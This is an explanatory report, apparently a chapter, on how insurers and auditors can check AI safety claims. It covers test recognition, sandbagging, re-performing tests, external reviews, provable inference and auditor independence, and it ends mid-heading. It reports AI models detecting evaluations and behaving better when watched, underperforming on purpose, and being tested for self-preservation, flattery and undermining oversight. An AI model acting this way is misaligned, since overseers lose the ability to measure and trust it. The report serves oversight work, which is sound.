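Models detect tests more often than they mention them in writing. Li and colleagues cite reports that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but may still detect them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

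The limit given by the rule of three could be too low if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 tests provide evidence about its behaviour with customers, so the limit should be 3/150, or 2 per cent, which is 20 times the 0.1 per cent the testers reported. The auditor usually does not know which tests the agent recognised, or whether recognising them changed its behaviour.

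### Why a model might underperform on purpose

A clean result on a test of dangerous abilities may reflect sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring badly. Researchers had shown by 2025 that language models can do this on chosen tests, but this does not show how often a model on sale does so without instructions. In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that a model with bad intentions would gain little by looking weak, because people would use it less and give it fewer chances to cause harm. METR disagreed, arguing that such a model might hide its abilities to mislead researchers about how quickly abilities were growing and wait for a better opportunity.

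A model may behave differently during tests because of *sycophancy*, a tendency to give people what they seem to want, rather than a hidden plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic became better at spotting the signs of a test. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming. An auditor who finds a difference between tests and real use should therefore be cautious about the motive but still report the difference, which poses the same risk to the retailer's customers in either case.

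### What auditors can do about recognised tests

The most promising remedy is to make the test look real. In Williams and colleagues' study, replayed conversations looked hardly more like tests than real traffic did. For agents that use tools, the surroundings must look real too. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' replies, then asked a judge to pick the real record from pairs of real and imitated ones. When the imitating model had little information, the judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only access to other services. The retailer's testers could use plausible order histories and a dummy payment system that replies as slowly as the real one. Attacks are harder to make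 realistic, because few real customers behave like attackers and an unusual request may itself suggest a test.

Auditors can also tell the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that shows a recognisable behaviour, called a marker, when it takes a prompt for a test. A sentence in the system prompt denying that this was a test almost eliminated the marker. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model after deploying it. It is unclear whether the denial would work as well on models that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Customers' chats also don't include that sentence, so the auditor would be testing a slightly different system from the one customers use.

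With white-box access, researchers can try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. In the marker experiment this worked less well than changing the prompt, but Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such internal changes did shift safety-relevant behaviour. If the agent fails more often when the signs are suppressed, its clean results were partly due to recognising the test. If nothing changes, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong signs.

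Li and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside each result, how easily models can recognise the test, so that readers can discount a clean score on an obvious test. Their measurements assume that models answer honestly when asked whether something is a test. Nobody has yet checked this assumption, and a model that was hiding its abilities could also hide that it recognises a test.

The auditor can avoid relying on the model's answers by comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use. Graders assess the test conversations and a random sample of real ones about self-harm, without knowing which are which. If the agent failed in none of 3,000 tests but in 6 of 3,000 real conversations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have recognised the tests, the tests may have been too easy, or customers may have been using a different configuration. In each case, the auditor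 should base the conclusion about claim A on the real conversations.

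## A company's own evidence compared with independently reproduced evidence

An insurer usually sees a company's own test results before any outsider's. Suppose the retailer's staff ran 1,000 attacks on release 4.2 and reported 2 failures. That is 1 in 500, well under claim A's limit of 1 in 200. The report could mislead the insurer in four ways:

- **False reporting:** the retailer knows that the figure is wrong.
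- **Mistakes:** someone miscounted, or tested the wrong version.
- **Selective reporting:** the retailer ran several tests and published the best one.
- **Flawed design:** the figure is correct, but the test does not measure what the claim covers.

An outsider can remove more of these errors by taking over more of the work.

| Step | What it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Nothing | All four errors |
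| Reported internal test | Mistakes and design flaws visible in the report | False and selective reporting, hidden mistakes |
| Outsider's review of the test | Many design flaws, mistakes in the analysis | Invented or missing records, faults that appear only when the test runs |
| Witnessed test | False reporting of that run | Design flaws, earlier runs that nobody mentioned |
| Re-performance with the company's materials | False reporting, most mistakes, lucky runs | Design flaws and scoring errors built into the materials |
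| Independent reproduction with the auditor's own tests | The company's design flaws and choice of cases | The auditor's own mistakes and blind spots |
| Agreement among several outsiders | Errors peculiar to one auditor | Blind spots that all of them share |

### Reviewing the test

Suppose the retailer's test had three problems that its figure doesn't show. None of the 1,000 attacks used Spanish slang. The grading program counted any answer that opened with an apology as a refusal, although the agent sometimes apologises and then gives the method. And the retailer ran four rounds of attacks and reported only the best result.

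A reviewer with the prompts and the transcripts could find the first two problems in about a day. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review, in which assessors ask whether a test measures what the company says it measures, for example whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. The Forum recommends reviewing early, while the company can still change the design, and warns that a review cannot catch faults that emerge only when someone runs the test.

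The other three rounds are harder to find, because the retailer can simply leave them out of the file. They also matter more than they might seem to. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.6 per cent, it breaks claim A, and 1,000 attacks will produce six failures on average. By luck, a single round will still produce four or fewer, and so appear to pass, about 29 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of four rounds appears to pass is

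1 − 0.71⁴ ≈ 75 per cent.

### Watching the test and repeating it

An auditor who watches the retailer run the test can confirm that the program ran, which version it tested, and what it reported, so the retailer can't invent the result. But the retailer can still rehearse, and seeing one good run doesn't tell the auditor about earlier bad ones. The auditor should therefore choose the day and the order of the prompts, and keep the complete output.

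To re-perform a company's test, the auditor needs the exact prompts, the system prompt and filter settings, the sampling settings that control how random the answers are, the tools, the scoring guide and the grading program. The auditor also needs the company's original answers to compare the two runs attack by attack. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that assessors with limited resources repeat the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that repeating tests often exposes errors in the original software, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in a prompt.

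Two honestly conducted runs will seldom agree exactly. Suppose the auditor repeats the retailer's 1,000 attacks and finds seven failures instead of two. If the true rate was the same both times, chance would split nine failures at least this unevenly about 18 per cent of the time, so the auditor has no grounds for an accusation. A split of ten and two would happen only about 4 per cent of the time and would need an explanation. In the first example, the auditor could legitimately pool the runs only if the retailer's run was not the best of several. The pooled result, 9 failures in 2,000 attacks, would be just inside the limit.

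Re-performance also repeats some mistakes. If the auditor uses the retailer's grading program, the program will again count apologies as refusals, so the auditor has to grade at least a sample of the answers without it.

Repeating a company's test can require research when documentation is missing. Borislav Mavrin repeated a coding test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download, and got 60.4 per cent, against OpenAI's published 60.7. Mavrin had to work out how the model used software tools, because OpenAI had not documented it. The close match is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score correctly, but it doesn't show whether the coding test predicts useful work.

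### Confirmation and robustness

The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by whether the outsider uses the company's method or a different one. In a *confirmation* assessment, the outsider works within the company's method by reviewing the design, checking whether the results support the conclusion, or repeating the tests. In a *robustness* assessment, the outsider applies a different method to see whether the conclusion still holds. The Forum also describes outsiders who supply expertise or extra staff for a company's own testing. It says this work is less about evaluating safety claims, though a company may present it as outside scrutiny.

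Independent reproduction is a test of robustness. The auditor writes new attacks, including some in Spanish slang, grades the answers and estimates the failure rate separately. If 2,000 such attacks produce four failures, the insurer has good support for claim A, whatever the retailer did in its own test. But the result doesn't show that the retailer reported its own figure honestly, which matters if the insurer has to rely on the retailer's reports between audits. An auditor with enough time should therefore examine the retailer's own evidence as well.

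An auditor's own test can also be unreliable. When METR used its own set of software tasks to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR handled the data. If OpenAI's figure had differed from METR's, readers could not have assumed that METR's was right.

Using several auditors reduces this problem if they work differently from one another. If each of three auditors has a 30 per cent chance of missing a weakness, and they miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is under 3 per cent. If all three start from the same public list of attacks, that chance could be close to 30 per cent.

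### Where the company's own evidence is better

Insiders know which parts of a system were hard to build, can see every version and have months to test it, while an outsider has two weeks. If a company's engineer reports a successful attack that outside testers cannot reproduce, the auditor should first suspect the testers' setup. A company has little reason to invent a failure of its own product, so the evidence it reports against the product deserves more trust than the evidence it reports in favour.

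Some tests are also too expensive to repeat. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a larger model it planned to release for download. In its description of the model, OpenAI reported that the default version did not reach "High", its internal threshold for dangerous ability, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But anyone with the model's weights could retrain it to be more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried this first, using *malicious fine-tuning*, further training aimed at removing refusals and improving harmful skills.

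*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the retrained models scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, across the company's internal tests. Since o3 was itself below the "High" threshold, OpenAI concluded that the retrained models were too. On biology tests, they did no better, or only marginally better, than the best models already available to download. Because the fine-tuning took so many resources, OpenAI asked outsiders to review the methods and results rather than repeat the work.

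### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI gave METR (2025), one of the reviewers, an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a different retrained model, o4-mini. METR and the other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting. OpenAI had limited the scope to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or added new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

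METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of questions about laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which the earlier model o3 had not beaten the human experts' score, so a small error in it could have changed the verdict on a model. METR asked for further checks. An earlier version of the test was found to overestimate performance, and OpenAI ran all the models again on a corrected one. The correction favoured OpenAI, since lower scores made its models look less dangerous, but the error needed fixing either way. OpenAI also added training data that was closer to ProtocolQA, made up of biology procedures in which o3 had planted errors for the model to find.

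METR counted five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented. It had also asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High", and considered this only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it decided through a holistic process, and later that it had registered thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share these thresholds, so readers could learn how the models had scored but not which scores would have been too high.

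OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR's figures add up to 8, perhaps because METR did not count the one that was partly addressed. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication and required one material edit, which removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR said the edit did not change its conclusions.

The review corrected flaws in the test's design that simply repeating the test would have copied. But METR did not run any of the tests, so it could not have found a software fault that left no trace in the documents, or a bad result that OpenAI had kept out of them.

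### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Rival developers have the skills and computing power that most outside auditors lack. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, then published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its own models, so the results reflect the models themselves more than the products on sale.

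Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and ability to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Every model except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which did well at obeying a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time on questions designed to make models invent facts, so they made fewer false statements but gave fewer useful answers.

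This was a robustness assessment because neither company chose the tests for its own models. A developer that has used a test for months may have trained its model, even unintentionally, to do well on it. A rival's model has had no such preparation, so the test is a fairer check on that model, but using it to compare the two models would be unfair. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models far better than the other's.

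The two companies build similar products with similar methods, so they may share blind spots. Competitors may also exaggerate each other's faults, or understate them in the hope of the same treatment. Publishing at the same time limits these biases a little, but an insurer would want the testing done by an outsider with no product to sell.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest published look inside a company concerned the speed of AI research, not a safeguard. It is still useful here because readers can compare the company's public statement with an outsider's estimate from the company's own data. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies.

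METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the internal data included measures from several stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

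In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR could read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

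| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Research with AI and without it | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private report, August | The same | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of test scores | Growth since October 2025 and before it | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
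| The same analysis with other developers' models added | The same | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, October | Current progress on well-specified tasks and progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The test scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

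These figures don't clearly contradict Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of less than two. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to reach that number is 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7. That is below two, but AI was already giving researchers some help in METR's baseline period, so the factor compared with no AI at all would be higher. METR's estimate also describes October, while Anthropic's statement dates from August. METR made the narrower criticism that calling the factor roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two. Anthropic had left its own doubt out of the public version.

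The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

This was a much stronger check than the survey METR had criticised in its review of the February report. METR (2026) objected to that survey partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The difficulty showed again in October, when the average answer in informal polls of Anthropic's staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead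 of two days may still wait weeks for the training run.

Inside access also produced a result that nobody could have learned from publicly available models. According to Mowshowitz, adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change in the trend more likely than a single jump.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it did not test the unreleased models or ask to. Instead, it reanalysed scores that Anthropic had produced. This reanalysis could reveal a mistaken calculation or an overconfident conclusion, but not a fault in how Anthropic had run the tests. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on the question by then.

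### What readers can check when the evidence is secret

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that many of its conclusions matched his own.

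Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent, but readers still can't reproduce the finding.

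Outsiders can check some of the evidence. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions rest on hidden material. Anyone can test the public part by fitting a trend to the scores of released models and seeing how much the result depends on the starting date. When Anthropic releases a model that METR counted as internal, outsiders can measure it and compare their score with the one METR used.

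METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Although Mowshowitz may be right to infer that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, this uncertainty makes it risky to guess what the redacted evidence shows.

Readers should also count sources of evidence, not articles. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts for AI that could replace human researchers after reading the estimate in METR's report, so an error by METR would affect both analyses.

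Cotra's conclusion also assumes that METR's baseline was as fast as the one in Anthropic's policy, which METR's estimate does not establish. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow then. If so, twice that rate could still be below the policy's threshold.

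A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would help more than further commentary on the public version. A company could also publish a hash of each redacted document, so a court or regulator who later obtained a copy could confirm it was the version the evaluator saw.

### Proving which model answered

Even an auditor with excellent tests may not know which model is answering. The retailer's supplier could send the auditor's messages to a more cautious model than the one customers use. The supplier will not hand over the weights for comparison because they are its most valuable property. An auditor has two ways to check the model's identity without receiving the weights.

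One method uses secure hardware. The supplier loads the model into a protected part of a processor, which even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the loaded weights and software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with one from the service that customers use. If the hashes match, the tested system and the service run the same model. The auditor can also encrypt the test prompts so that the supplier never sees them.

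The processor runs the model much as usual, so attestation requires far less computation than a cryptographic proof. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and the supplier physically possesses the chip. Security researchers have extracted attestation signing keys from commercial processors, and a supplier with a stolen key could sign a false statement.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method in which the provider first publishes a *commitment* to a model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it.

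It may seem surprising that anyone can check such a calculation without repeating it. An older method, due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, illustrates the idea. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications. Suppose someone claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. Instead of multiplying them again, the checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

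*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This check takes far less work than the full multiplication. A wrong *C* passes each check at most half the time, so it passes 20 checks less than once in a million. Modern proofs use more complex mathematics to cover a whole model and keep its weights secret, but they also rely on random checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

### What the proofs cost and what they leave open

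Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare have built FlashProve, a working prototype. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text. The costs below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
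| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Work compared with ordinary use of the model | About 72 times per processor, and 94 at the heaviest load |

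A company is unlikely to pay 72 times as much to serve every customer just to produce proofs, but an audit needs fewer of them. If each of the auditor's 2,000 attacks took one request of 1,024 tokens, a single processor could produce the proofs in a little over five hours. They would fill about 38 gigabytes, and the auditor could check them in under ten hours. Attacks of 50 messages would require much more computation.

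The auditor could also ask for proofs of answers given to ordinary customers, if the supplier can produce them afterwards. Suppose the supplier secretly sends 5 per cent of chats to a cheaper model. It could not produce valid proofs for those answers, and a random sample of 59 answers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The supplier must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

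FlashProve is a prototype. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is sound. However, Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so a person has to compare them. The test on Llama also doesn't show how much computation proofs would need for the larger commercial models that a retailer might rent.

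A valid proof would not settle claim A either. It would show that the committed model produced a given answer to a given input, but the retailer's output filter runs outside the model, so the auditor would need separate evidence that the filter was on.

Most importantly, proving a test's results does not make the test itself better. If the retailer's 1,000 attacks contain no Spanish slang, the supplier can prove every refusal, but a customer who writes in that slang may still get a method of self-harm from the agent. The retailer could also obtain valid proofs for all four rounds of attacks and publish only the round with the best results. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the prompts, record how many there are before the test starts and require a proof for every answer.

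## Auditors' independence, access and right to publish

An auditor can choose the prompts and demand a proof for every answer only if the contract allows it. The contract also determines who picks the auditor, what the auditor may examine, who can delay or cut the report, and who can end the work early. Any of these terms can make the report weaker evidence, even if the auditor is skilled and honest.

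### How a contract can weaken a good audit

Suppose the retailer, rather than its insurer, hires the firm that tests claim A, and the contract lets the retailer keep the report private. Assume that half of all agents meet the claim and a competent firm reaches the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. If every retailer had to commission one audit and publish it, an agent that passed would have a 90 per cent chance of meeting the claim.

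Now suppose each retailer can hire up to three firms in turn and show the insurer only a favourable report. If the firms make their mistakes independently, an agent that breaks the claim has a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable report. Almost every agent that meets the claim gets one too. The chance that an agent with a favourable report meets the claim is then

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.271) ≈ 79 per cent.

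The share of bad agents among those that pass has risen from 10 to 21 per cent, although no auditor did anything wrong. The insurer can prevent this by choosing the audit firm or by making the retailer disclose every audit it commissioned.

Other contract terms can also hide or delay bad results. If the retailer limits the tests to English, the auditor can truthfully report no failures even if the system fails in other languages, so the report should list what the retailer excluded. If the retailer may hold the report for 90 days, a failure found in December may not reach the insurer until March, after it has renewed the policy. A retailer that can cancel without giving a reason may do so after the first bad result. The contract can discourage this by requiring the retailer to pay the full fee anyway and allowing the auditor to announce that the work ended early.

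### Who pays

An audit firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient with it. The usual example from accounting is Arthur Andersen, which earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the company's board instead of its managers, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

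Someone other than the company being audited could pay for the audit. An insurer loses money if a report is wrongly favourable, though it might use an overly harsh one to justify a higher premium. A government can run the tests itself, as UK AISI does, but its testers then depend on political support. Companies could also pay into a common fund, and a separate body would assign auditors and pay them from it.

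*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where each factory ordinarily chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others would re-measure some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than an AI model's willingness to deceive.

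METR and Apollo Research, the two best-known AI safety evaluators, have opposite policies on taking money from AI companies. METR is funded mostly by donations, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, normally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

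Apollo's approach could support many more evaluators than donations can, but a firm with few clients would still suffer from losing one. METR avoids that pressure but depends on its donors. Some of its free tokens are unavoidable because testing a model requires using it, but those it spends on its other research are closer to a gift.

### Job offers and old colleagues

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. One question on the standard's checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation works "simultaneously" for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

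Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, though the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, but readers who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. American accountants who discuss a job with an audit client must tell their firm and leave the engagement. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about ties from the previous 48 months.

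AEF-1 is also weak on competitors' influence over evaluators. It bars the company under evaluation from financially controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's equity stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

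*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also criticised people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is strongly interested in AI risk. Another complaint concerns METR's investigation of a security breach that affected OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended.

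AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained a large model will know where its problems tend to be, but they may also know the engineers whose work is under review, so the concern about bias remains.

The two complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator who believes that AI could destroy humanity will probably overstate a danger, while one whose friends work at the company will probably understate it. An insurer can't assume that these biases cancel out, but it can ask what ties each evaluator has, exclude anyone with a direct interest and look for an evaluator with different ties.

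### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

METR used to reject the title of auditor, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR did this early work under a confidentiality agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a launch. METR also lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. For example, OpenAI did not let it retrain GPT-4 or test the final version.

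Companies offered much more in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of *embedded evaluators* the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

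On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asks for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors;
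- access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation and coercion;
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

The forum's members would do some of this work themselves, so they had an interest in the terms. But the last condition would bring them more competition. It also addresses a problem that no contract with a single evaluator can solve, which is that nobody else can tell whether a group misread evidence that only it has seen.

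Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. By this description, a company could choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator can run tests without reaching a conclusion that others can rely on. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself, and one official said that companies were free to slow down their own models if they thought the situation so dire. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the companies' measures rested only on their goodwill.

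### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The details of Anthropic's terms below come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Most of the details of OpenAI's terms come from its own and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The term on delays comes directly from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

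| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo for four months; separate teams from the others |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined subject for each assessor |
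| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information; for Apollo, this can include evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
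| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the partners are credible and the company signed voluntarily. But he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but didn't mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is retreating from that pledge and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

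An audit with a defined scope can be as useful as a broader one. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence can support or undermine each claim, whereas a broad review of a company may leave auditors with only general impressions.

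The disadvantage of a defined scope is that auditors have less freedom to investigate unexpected findings. METR can set its own priorities for the first OpenAI assessment, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Odd behaviour in a smaller run would fall outside the agreed assessment, even if METR heard about it. METR's team at Anthropic has a broader brief and could investigate such behaviour more easily.

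The rule about staff conversations could matter just as much. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, which OpenAI may refuse to give. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

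Goodfire will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an insurer shouldn't count it as an audit.

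### What redaction does to a conclusion

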